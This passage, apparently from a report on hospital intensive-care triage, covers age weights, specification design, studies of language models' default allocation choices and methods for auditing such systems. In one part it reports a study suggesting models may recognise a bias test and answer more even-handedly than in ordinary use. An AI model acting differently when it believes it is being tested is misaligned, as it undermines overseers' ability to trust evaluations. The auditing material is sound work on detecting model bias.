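NICE checks whether other changes to its methods will affect the weights. When NICE planned to adopt new values for a standard health questionnaire, its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* concluded that the severity weight would stay the same in most appraisals. A hospital that changes its survival model should likewise check whether the change affects its age weight.

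### Letting scarcity change the weight

The right amount of priority may depend on how bad the shortage is. In the 2026 model of "endogenous inequality aversion" by Echenique and colleagues, concern for the worst-off patient can shrink as everyone's prospects worsen. The degree of concern is "endogenous" because the model calculates it from the patients' survival chances, so nobody sets it separately.

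In its simplest version, the model gives each possible allocation a score v that satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest,

where "average" and "lowest" refer to the patients' chances of survival under that allocation. The score appears on both sides because it also sets the weight on the worst-off patient. When v is near 0, almost only the average counts, and when v is near 1, almost only the lowest chance does. Solving for v gives

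v = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest).

Applied to the two patients, the model finds them almost level.

| | Average chance | Lowest chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to the 8-year-old | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.319 |
| Bed to the 68-year-old | 0.425 | 0.10 | 0.321 |

The older patient narrowly gets the bed. If better staffing raised all four survival chances by a fifth, the scores would be 0.372 and 0.367, and the child would get the bed. If all four chances halved, the scores would be 0.172 and 0.183, and the older patient would get it by a clearer margin.

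The same shift appears with many patients. In one of Echenique and colleagues' examples, a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% for frail patients and from 50% to 100% for strong ones. With 50 ventilators for every 100 patients, the model gives frail patients priority if they make up less than about 19% of the total. With 20 ventilators, the threshold is 15%. If 17% of a hospital's patients were frail and it followed the model, it would therefore switch to treating strong patients first when its supply fell from 50 ventilators per 100 patients to 20.

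The model assumes that if people accept an unequal outcome in place of an equal one, they should still accept it when everyone's prospects shrink in proportion. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite assumption, under which concern for the worst-off grows as conditions worsen. They suggest this could describe vaccination, where the most vulnerable come first while immunity is low, and note that some governments have moved education money towards vulnerable students in a crisis. The mathematics shows which rules fit which assumption, but a board still has to argue for one of them.

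Two features make the model risky to copy directly into software. First, it gives no priority to children as such. The 8-year-old benefits only because her chance without the bed is lower than the older patient's, and if the two chances were reversed, concern for the worst-off would favour him. Second, the model depends so heavily on the single worst-off patient that the arrival of someone the bed cannot help can change who gets it, which should not happen. Suppose conditions are good enough for the child to get the bed, and a third patient arrives who has a 1% chance of survival whatever anyone does. The lowest chance is now 1% under either choice, so only the average matters and the bed goes to the 68-year-old.

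In a simpler version, the board could approve a weight of 1.3 for normal times and 1 for a declared crisis. In a crisis, getting a bed is more likely to determine whether somebody lives, so a departure probably does more harm. Some people would want the reverse, because children are most likely to go without a bed in a crisis.

### What the specification must contain

A written specification should let a programmer who has never met the board build the rule, and let an outside reader work out what the rule would do. The numbers below are only an example.

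| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Patients under 18 at the time of the request for a bed |
| Evidence of age | Date of birth in the hospital record, confirmed by a document or a parent |
| Permitted inputs | A closed list of clinical measurements, diagnoses and age in years |
| Size of the weight | 1.2, multiplying survival benefit, with no other weight on top |
| Maximum price | 0.06 expected lives in one decision, and a review when the total for the year reaches 1 |
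| Approval | The ethics board, with the date, the vote, the reasons and any dissent |
| Expiry | After 12 months, when the weight returns to 1 unless the board renews it |

Under this specification, the 68-year-old gets the bed in the harder case because his benefit is 0.55 and the child's weighted benefit is 0.54. In the original case his benefit was 0.50, so the child would get the bed, at a loss of 0.05 in unweighted benefit. Including a few worked cases like these in the document would help the programmer catch mistakes that can be hard to see in a formula alone.

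The specification should state the date on which age is measured for each purpose. Under the US lung policy, a child keeps the bonus if she was under 18 at registration, but the survival formulas use her age on the day a lung becomes available. Both choices are sensible, since a patient should not lose priority by waiting and a prediction should use current facts. A programmer given only the word "age" could easily use the same date for both. The specification should also cover patients who arrive unconscious and without identification. One option is to let two clinicians record that a patient is clearly a child, mark the age as an estimate, and correct it later. Nobody should enter a false date of birth to get around the rule, as the transplant network did for children like Sarah Murnaghan.

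The entry on expiry has to specify what the software does when the approval runs out. If it simply stops, staff will renew the approval in a hurry, so returning to the survival baseline is safer. The board should also review the weight early if the survival model is replaced or any other part of the score changes.

### Keeping names, photographs and publicity out

The most reliable way to stop a system from using a name is not to supply it. An instruction to ignore names is weaker, particularly with a language model, which may be influenced by a name even when instructed to ignore it. The specification should list the fields that the system may receive, and the software should reject any record that contains others. A list of banned fields would always be incomplete, because someone could add a field for "family contact" or "press interest" after the board has met.

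Each patient can enter the ranking under a random case number. The hospital removes the name, photograph, address and exact date of birth, and passes on age in years. It should also leave out information that reflects attention rather than illness, since a well-known patient is likely to have more calls made about them, longer notes and a file that staff recheck more often.

Free-text notes are the most likely way for publicity to still influence the ranking. A note may mention that a child's parents were on television or that a minister's office called. If the system needs facts from the notes, a separate step should copy them into the permitted fields and discard the rest. A language model could do this, but the model that ranks the patients should receive only the fields and have no access to web search. Even without a name, a rare diagnosis, an age and a city may be enough to identify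 a child who has been in the news. The city can be left out, but the diagnosis has to stay because it affects survival.

A doctor who has seen the television report could still record a patient as slightly sicker than she is. For inputs that depend on judgement, the specification can require a second clinician who is treating neither patient, and it can require the system to keep every earlier value with the name of whoever changed it. Staff will need the patient's identity to bring the right person to the bed, so a separate file can link case numbers to names. Staff should be able to open it only after the system has recorded the ranking.

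## Testing what language models choose

A hospital might ask a language model to choose between two patients without saying whether age or publicity should count. The answer the model usually gives in such a case is its default. Researchers measure defaults by giving a model the same invented cases many times. Their results date quickly because companies replace their models within months, so the generation of model tested matters as much as the finding.

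### Younger and older patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to give a kidney to one of two patients, described only by age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers ran the same 14 pairs 60 times with each model. When the patients differed only in age, the models generally picked the younger one, as most people do.

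The models' choices no longer matched people's when age conflicted with another factor. In a second experiment, the models compared the eight invented patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey, who were 30 or 70 and differed in drinking and health. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the 30-year-old, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B chose the rare drinker regardless of age. People, like the DeepSeek models, mostly put age first, but they could switch to the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

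All four models favour the younger of two patients who differ only in age, but a hospital that tested only such pairs would miss a large difference between the models. Between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, the two DeepSeek models would choose the 30-year-old, and the other two would choose the 70-year-old. In effect, age was an absolute priority for the DeepSeek models and at most a tie-breaker for the others. In other contested cases, models also gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and less to time spent waiting, which favours younger patients even if the prompt never mentions age.

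Only one of these studies asked models to choose between a child and a pensioner. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) gave nine models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation a choice among people aged 8, 35 and 70. The models had to choose whom to help in two dilemmas and whom to harm in two others. They mostly chose to throw the 70-year-old out of an overloaded hot air balloon that was about to crash, but when a car's brakes failed, they mostly chose to hit the 8-year-old.

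The order of the options may explain this apparent reversal. In the study's list of ages, 8 comes first and 70 comes last. When the study compared people by clothing, the models mostly threw out the person in luxury dress, who was listed last, and hit the person in modest dress, who was listed first. Xu and colleagues used one fixed wording for each dilemma, so their results can't separate a preference about age from a tendency to pick the first or last option. Any hospital that runs such a test should present each pair in both orders.

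### A named child and an anonymous crisis

Raiyan (2026) collected 51,955 valid answers from 16 models in March and April 2026 for *Narrative over Numbers*, the largest study of identified victims. Its ten experiments adapt the donation studies described earlier. A model had $5 and could give any whole number of dollars to charity. Some prompts told the story of Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Mali, and others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people.

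In the first experiment, which had 3,726 trials, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the girl and $3.79 in response to statistics. The pooled effect size (d) was 0.223, about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found for people. The effect varied widely between models. Eight gave significantly more to the girl, two gave significantly less, and the other six showed no clear difference.

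| Model | Named girl | Statistics | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
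| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

A tiny difference can produce a large d when a model's answers hardly vary. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a d of −0.30 on a difference of five cents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small instruction-tuned Llama gave the full $5 every time, so the test could not detect a preference in either model. Leaving them out raises the pooled d to 0.265.

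The same caution applies to Raiyan's main explanation, that training a model to be helpful strengthens the effect. The evidence comes from two Llama 3 70B models, a base model trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned model has a d almost three times as large, but the difference in dollars grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. That model had also reached the $5 limit for the girl, so it might have given her more without the limit. Raiyan attributes the reversed effect in models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to an emphasis on reasoning. That is possible, but the type of model doesn't reliably predict the effect, since GPT-OSS-120B has a d of 1.55 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B has a d of −0.19.

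Asking a model to reason first might seem a natural remedy. It made the effect larger in an experiment with 8,238 trials.

| Instruction | Named girl | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Reason step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan suggests that a model that starts with a sympathetic sentence goes on to write more of them, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. Only the utilitarian instruction removed the difference on average, and some models reacted very differently from the average. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the statistical victims (d = −1.10).

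Warning the models about the bias did not help. When asked directly, they described the effect correctly 94.5% of the time. But after reading a paragraph about it, they gave the girl the same amount as before and cut their gifts to statistical victims by 18 cents, which widened the gap from $0.36 to $0.54. In Small and colleagues' experiment, teaching people about the bias cut gifts to the girl and left gifts to statistical victims unchanged, so the models' result is closer to the opposite of the human one, although Raiyan compares the two. The effect also remained (d = 0.27) with another prompt that called the preference irrational and instructed the models to treat cases consistently.

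The preference also persisted when the two causes appeared side by side. When asked to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions of people, the models gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. This part of the study is closest to triage because the two causes compete for the same money.

Several of the other experiments suggest that the models were not responding mainly to a name. Changing "a person in need" to "a 7-year-old child in need" raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase from any single detail. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered it, and a full life story brought it back up. When victims were fully described, their number made little difference. One child and a group of eight each received about $3.60, although in earlier human studies identification had raised gifts only for a single victim. In another experiment, one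 victim received $3.29 and three million received $2.38.

The models' answers also varied with the unrelated task they did first. They gave the girl $3.35 after a word exercise about feelings and $2.84 after arithmetic, while gifts to statistical victims barely changed. Every group did a task, so either exercise could have caused the difference. In the last experiment, models gave about 28 cents more to identified victims from nearby countries than to those from distant ones, but GPT-OSS-20B accounted for much of that gap.

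These experiments differ from triage in several ways. The models lost nothing by giving away imaginary money and could give any amount, whereas a bed goes to one patient. No prompt stated a survival benefit, and "millions affected" is a poor stand-in for one patient who will probably arrive tomorrow. In nine of the ten experiments, the models were also told that they were participants in a behavioural study and should answer "as a person would", so those experiments may partly measure how well models imitate people. The results still support keeping names and life stories out of the ranking, because telling the models to be consistent was not enough.

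### Lotteries and equal shares

In the kidney study, the models could also choose a coin toss for the same 14 pairs, but they rarely did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the option most often, but still far less often than people did.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) found almost the reverse. The study tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for 19 configurations. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or using drugs. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so 9.4% of the time in reasoning mode and 24.7% of the time without it. Most configurations chose at random in nearly every answer.

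The models held the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they rated allocation on that basis as much more unfair (5.6 against 3.9 out of seven). Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning and found that in most of these answers the models acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

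Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" had no real effect, so wording does not explain the contrast with the earlier kidney study. Hosseini and colleagues point to differences between the cases instead. Their two patients differed only in the behaviour, and the description made its medical effects equal, so a model that disregarded the behaviour had little else to decide on. In the earlier study, patients also differed in age or dependants. A board therefore cannot assume that a model which flips a coin when patients differ only in smoking would also flip one between an 8-year-old and a 68-year-old.

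The preference for equal treatment also depends on the format of the task. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different circumstances, equal splits almost disappeared. Unequal splits are unsurprising when circumstances differ, but the average gap between racial groups also grew from $36 to $121, even though the study balanced circumstances across the groups.

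Lukk suggests that models may recognize the first format as a test of bias. Whatever the reason, the same could happen with age, which the study did not cover. A choice between two patients who differ only in age, one 8 and the other 68, is an obvious test, and a model might answer it more even-handedly than a real request. Hiding the age comparison among cases that differ in other ways would give a better idea of how the model responds in ordinary use.

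Blame also affected the results in Lukk's study, unlike in the kidney cases. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem such as alcoholism. One possible reason for the difference is that money can be divided, so a model can give someone less without giving them nothing. Another is that Lukk's prompts offered no lottery.

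A second study from August 2026, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues), tested 11 models released in the previous two years, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on 208 cases. Each case offered two defensible actions that served different values. The models chose the action labelled "justice" in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered one, more often than for any other value. Within justice, they chose equal distribution of resources more often than priority for the sickest.

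The label "equality" is slightly misleading. Zhao and colleagues define it by asking whether a therapy costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses so much of a limited budget. A model that declines to fund such a drug may be protecting other patients, much as NICE does when it rejects the rule of rescue. The label therefore makes the result look like stronger evidence than it is that models would sacrifice benefit to divide resources equally.

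The study also found that choices varied with who was deciding. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the committees and individuals appeared in different cases, which may have called for different answers. Changing only the decision-maker's title in the same case would show whether the title itself affects the choice. A hospital should run this test before telling a model that it is advising an ethics board.

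### Firm answers to disputed questions

A language model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked about a hard case, even when doctors disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. It was no less consistent in the cases where the physicians were split.

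The models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a reader might think the recommendation was balanced. Without the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options. Rewording the ethically important sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing their meaning changed 23%. This suggests that the answers depend on a case's content as well as its wording.

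Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to four principles of medical ethics, and the models differed. Most fell within the range of individual physicians, but GPT-5.2 and three others gave respect for patients' wishes a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The ranking of models by how closely they matched the physicians changed less.

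The kidney study found that older models were just as consistent. Only 0.24% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 6.19% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with 17.31% of people's answers. These percentages must compare each model's answers with its own usual choice rather than with people's, because Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, contrary to most people, and reversing people's usual choice in even one of the 14 pairs would have put its figure above 7%. Such consistency is useful in a system that applies a rule but risky in one that has none.

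### Steering a model towards human choices

A board that dislikes a model's default choices can try to change them with instructions, examples or further training. General appeals to ethics have not worked well. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tested six models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation on 87 questions from START and JumpSTART training materials. Telling a model to follow utilitarian or duty-based principles either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The utilitarian instruction significantly reduced accuracy for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

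This result may differ from Raiyan's because the tasks differ. These questions had correct answers in a published protocol, so reasoning from general principles could lead a model away from them. The donation task had no protocol, and the successful instruction named the quantities to consider. A hospital should probably tell a model what to calculate and leave out the philosophy. Kirch and colleagues also found that the commercial models tended to put patients in too urgent a category, while the open models more often made the opposite mistake. Either error changes who waits, even though no one decided to depart from the protocol.

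The effect of examples is less predictable than one might hope. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) describes a physician's attempt to bring GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced closer to his own choices. He decided which patient in each of 200 pairs should get the next day's only free appointment. Each model's agreement with him was low, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the pairs marked as hard, kappa was between 0.01 and 0.11.

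Kohane then put 100 of his other decisions into the prompt. The effect varied widely between models and methods, and some models that had done well at first got worse. A small change to the target, giving priority to everyone with eye pain, changed which model did best. Kohane's own illustration shows why a few examples may not convey a view about age. A 2-week-old with heart valve disease would usually be seen before a 50-year-old with the same condition, but a 6-year-old with slightly abnormal cholesterol would wait behind a 50-year-old with an untreated cholesterol problem. A model given only the first pair might learn to put children first.

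Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples, worked better in the kidney study. The researchers used choices by 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained four small open models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58.0% of the choices correctly before fine-tuning and 76.7% after. When a coin toss was a third option, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%.

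The tuned models learned to toss coins roughly as often as people did, but mostly in different cases. Over 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. They therefore didn't learn what makes people hesitate. The test also used the same 132 people as the training, so it doesn't show that the models would match anyone else.

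A simple decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 77.6% of the forced choices after training on the same data, slightly more than the best language model. A board can also usually read a small tree and remove a branch it dislikes. There seems little reason to use a language model to reproduce a set of human choices about a few known facts.

### Why a default is not a policy

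Default priorities depend on both the model and the prompt. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash could reverse a hospital's priority between age and drinking without any vote or announcement. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt might similarly change the priority given to identified patients. An update from the supplier could also change these priorities, and the hospital might not hear of it.

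A default may still happen to match what the board wants. Most people favour the younger of two otherwise equal patients, and so did most of the models. But the board has to approve a figure for how much survival the model would give up for a child. That figure cannot be inferred from the match, and none of these studies measured it.

A hospital could measure the weight a model gives to age with the test suggested earlier for surveys. It would start with a survival benefit of 45 percentage points for both the 8-year-old and the 68-year-old, then raise the 68-year-old's until the model switched to him. If the model switched at 63, it would in effect be using an age weight of 1.4 (63 ÷ 45). Just below that point, choosing the child would give up almost 0.18 expected lives in one decision, three times the limit in the example specification. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which put age above everything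 else it was told, might never switch.

The result could also change with the order of the patients, the wording or the format, so the hospital would need to repeat the test while varying each one. If the switching point changes, the model has no stable age weight for the board to approve. Even if it doesn't, it is safer to have ordinary software multiply the survival benefits by the approved weight and compare the results.

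## Auditing a system in use

Suppose a hospital has used the example specification for a year. Patients under 18 get a weight of 1.2, no decision may lose more than 0.06 expected lives, and names and publicity must not affect the ranking. An auditor can check whether the system has followed these rules only if the hospital has recorded, for every decision, who was competing for the bed, each patient's inputs and predictions, the software version, the recommendation, and what staff then did.

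### Rebuilding the survival baseline

The auditor first reruns each decision from the stored predictions, with the age weight set to 1, to find whom the survival baseline would have chosen. Where someone else got the bed, the cause was the age weight, a staff override or a software fault.

Auditors should also check the model's predictions separately for each age group. Suppose the model predicted that 75% of 200 admitted children would survive, and 66% did. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 6 points, so the model probably overestimates children's survival. If its predictions for older patients are accurate, the 8-year-old in the opening case has a survival benefit of about 36 points (66 − 30) instead of 45. Her weighted score falls from 0.54 to 0.43, below the 68-year-old's 0.50. Choosing her would save 0.14 fewer expected lives than choosing the 68-year-old, rather than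 the 0.05 fewer that the hospital believed.

Predictions of survival without a bed are harder to check, because the hospital can compare them only with the outcomes of patients it refused. *Characteristics and Outcomes of Elderly Patients Refused to ICU* cites studies in which refusal became more common with age. A hospital may therefore have the least outcome data on young patients it refused and old patients it admitted.

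Hospitals can at least follow the patients they refuse intensive care. *Implications of ICU triage decisions on patient mortality* describes how the ELDICUS project did this in 11 hospitals in seven countries. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* reports that, of 231 patients whom doctors judged too well for intensive care and refused, two died within four days and 14 needed intensive care within a week.

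Comparing accepted with refused patients does not measure the benefit of a bed, though, because doctors chose who got one. In a study of 2,646 critically ill elderly patients, six-month mortality was 50.6% among those admitted to intensive care and 50.7% among the rest. Intensive care may not have reduced mortality, or doctors may have admitted sicker patients and brought their risk down to that of the others. *Designing and conducting a cluster-randomized trial of ICU admission for the elderly* describes the randomized trial that the same researchers then designed. A hospital that breaks ties by lottery also gets a little randomized evidence, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance.

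### Changing only a name, photograph or story

A system can be well calibrated for every group and still treat otherwise identical patients differently. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models triage 9,346 adult emergency cases twice, once as recorded and once with the patient's gender and first name changed. Within each triage level that DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which suggests good calibration. But when its answer changed with the patient's gender, it rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version.

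To test for favouritism towards identified patients, an auditor can rerun past decisions after adding a name or a line such as "parents interviewed on television" to one patient's record. The auditor should add this detail where staff enter records, even if the ranking software accepts only a closed list of fields, so that the test also catches any identifying information that leaks through to the software.

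If 300 paired cases show no change when a name is added, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

If a name changes the result in none of the pairs tested, the 95% upper bound on how often it does so is about 3 divided by the number of pairs. With 300 pairs, the bound is about 1%, so a hospital that makes 2,000 such decisions a year could still be changing up to about 20 of them because of a name. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. The cases should also include many close decisions, because a name is unlikely to change the result when one patient leads by 40 points.

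If some answers change, the auditor has to rule out randomness, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Young and Matthews ran 500 unchanged cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash, and only two of the 499 valid pairs differed. They did not repeat this check on the other models, but another of their tests gives a rough estimate of the randomness. They removed name, age and gender from every case, which should have made the two versions identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still changed its answer in 11.9% of pairs and Nemotron 3 Super in 63.5%. With gender and name included, the figures were 12.0% and 43.8%. Most of the changes in these two models were therefore probably random, and the study's headline range of 9.9% to 43.8% is a poor measure of how much gender matters.

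The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random changes should favour women and men about equally, but DeepSeek's went against women 2.15 times as often as against men. The net shift against women was about 4% of all pairs.

The same problem affects the study's test of names alone. Swapping a first name for another of the same gender and race changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, which is no more than its apparent noise. It changed 18.5% of Gemini's, but Young and Matthews ran that test through a different hosting service from the original answers, which may explain much of the difference. An auditor should run every case at least twice unchanged, on the same service, and then count the changes in each direction. If 12 of 300 answers change, nine in favour of the named patient and three against, the auditor would need more cases, because a split at least that uneven would arise by chance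 about 15% of the time.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a larger study with the same basic design. Researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million answers. They also ran each case without a label and compared the answers with a baseline from physicians (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025). For some cases labelled LGBTQIA+, models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the clinical facts justified. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income.

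The unlabelled version is worth copying because it shows whether a label raised one patient's priority or lowered the other's. The correction for multiple tests is also worth copying, because without it about six of the 128 comparisons (32 backgrounds times four questions) would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The main differences remained significant after the correction.

Sample size deserves more thought than it usually gets. For an earlier version of the study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* that they needed 252 cases per group to detect a small effect, which they defined as roughly a change from 50% to 60%. A change of that size would be unacceptable in a system that allocates intensive-care beds.

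Changing a label can show whether a model's answer changes, but not whether the new answer is worse. The UT Southwestern tests with stigmatizing labels avoid this problem because only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The tests used three open models and records from two hospitals, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Alexander reports that describing a patient as a frequent visitor led a model to switch away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording for the same facts, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

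This is the best of the three designs for auditing an emergency queue because the outcomes are known. Known outcomes are not quite enough for auditing bed allocation, because a patient's risk of deteriorating is not the same as how much the patient would benefit from a bed.

Photographs need a separate test, because testing only names doesn't show how a photograph would affect a model's decisions. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, researchers asked models to judge competence from faces. GPT-5 made the choice the researchers expected from the face's appearance in 94% of 600 trials, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 96%.

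### Changing only an age

A patient's name should never change a recommendation, but their age often should, because age helps to predict survival. If an auditor changes a patient's age from 68 to 8 and the patient moves up the list, the system may be giving children priority or may only be predicting that a child will recover better. The altered record may also be impossible, for example if it describes an 8-year-old who has smoked for 40 years.

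Age can change a model's diagnosis. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same headache, nausea and visual symptoms for patients of different ages and genders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 6.7% of young women to the emergency room, compared with 96.7% of men of the same age. At 65, the gap disappeared in all three models. The models tended to attribute the young women's symptoms to a pressure disorder most common in women of childbearing age, while for men they still considered a tumour or other mass. An auditor who changed only a woman's age could therefore also be changing the model's diagnosis.

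The auditor can solve this by holding predicted benefit fixed. If the software predicts survival first and ranks patients afterwards, the auditor can skip the first stage and enter the benefits directly. With the approved weight of 1.2, a child with a benefit of 0.20 should rank above an adult with 0.23 and below one with 0.25. If her benefit is 0.45, the limit of 0.06 per decision caps her advantage, so she should rank below any adult above 0.51. The auditor should then repeat the tests with the same benefits but with both patients entered as adults, and check that the patient with the larger benefit always ranks first.

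This is impossible if a language model predicts and ranks in one step. The auditor can state the benefits in the prompt, but the model may still make its own estimate from the ages. An alternative is to compare real decisions about patients with equal predicted benefit. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, developed a method for this called risk-adjusted regression. Adapted to beds, it fits

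log-odds of getting the bed = θ × (1 if under 18, otherwise 0) + g(predicted benefit),

where g is a flexible curve. If θ is zero, children and adults with equal benefits are equally likely to get a bed. A positive θ means that children have an advantage beyond what their predicted benefit explains.

Jung and colleagues use everything known about a person to predict the outcome, then adjust for that prediction alone. Adjusting for every recorded fact would be a mistake, because a variable such as "admitted from the children's ward" nearly identifies the children and would hide a preference for them. A fact that doctors saw but nobody recorded, such as how frail a patient looked, could also affect the result, so the method's last step calculates how strong its influence would have to be to explain that result.

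Comparing the survival rates of admitted children and admitted adults also won't show whether the system held both groups to the same standard. In Jung and colleagues' example, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 90% likely to repay. Its creditworthy white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, and its creditworthy Black applicants have a 99% chance. Black borrowers therefore repay more often, which makes it look as if the bank held them to a higher standard, although it applied the same one to everyone.

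### Estimating the age weight

The next step is to estimate the weight that the system applies in practice. A weight of w gives the child the bed when w × c is greater than a, where c and a are the child's and the adult's benefits, so the auditor can fit

log-odds of choosing the child = k × [ln w − ln(a ÷ c)]

to past choices between a child and an adult, leaving out those that the limit per decision settled. The constant k measures how sharply choices switch from one patient to the other. The child and the adult are equally likely to get the bed when a ÷ c equals w.

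Suppose children got the bed in 79% of choices where the adult had 1.1 times as much to gain, in 50% where the adult had 1.3 times as much, and in 24% where the adult had 1.5 times as much. The estimated weight is then 1.3, above the 1.2 the board approved. If the 95% range runs from 1.22 to 1.39, the system is favouring children more than the board approved. If it runs from 1.1 to 1.5, the auditor needs more data. Children's share of the beds also falls gradually, whereas software that followed the formula exactly would switch abruptly from children to adults at 1.2, so staff or a language model must be affecting the results.

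*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a general version of this method and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. The programme gave indigenous households priority, but they benefited so much more that its ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower for them than for other households. Similarly, a hospital that admits a high proportion of children may be giving them no extra weight, or even too little.

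The approach has also recovered a known rule. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) inferred priorities from American liver allocation and found that need counted about 139 times as much as benefit, with both measured in days. This fits the MELD score, which measures only need.

Any such estimate depends on the predicted benefits. If the model overstates every child's benefit by a quarter, for example by predicting 45 points when the true benefit is 36, an approved weight of 1.2 works like a weight of 1.5. The auditor should estimate the weight once with the original predictions, to check whether the software applies the approved weight, and again with recalibrated predictions, to show how much survival the hospital is actually giving up for children.

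### Adding up the price

For each decision that differed from the survival baseline, the auditor subtracts the chosen patient's benefit from the greatest benefit available. A year's total might look like this:

| Why the patient with less to gain got the bed | Decisions | Average loss | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved age weight | 18 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Staff override with no new medical fact | 4 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
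| Software fault | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

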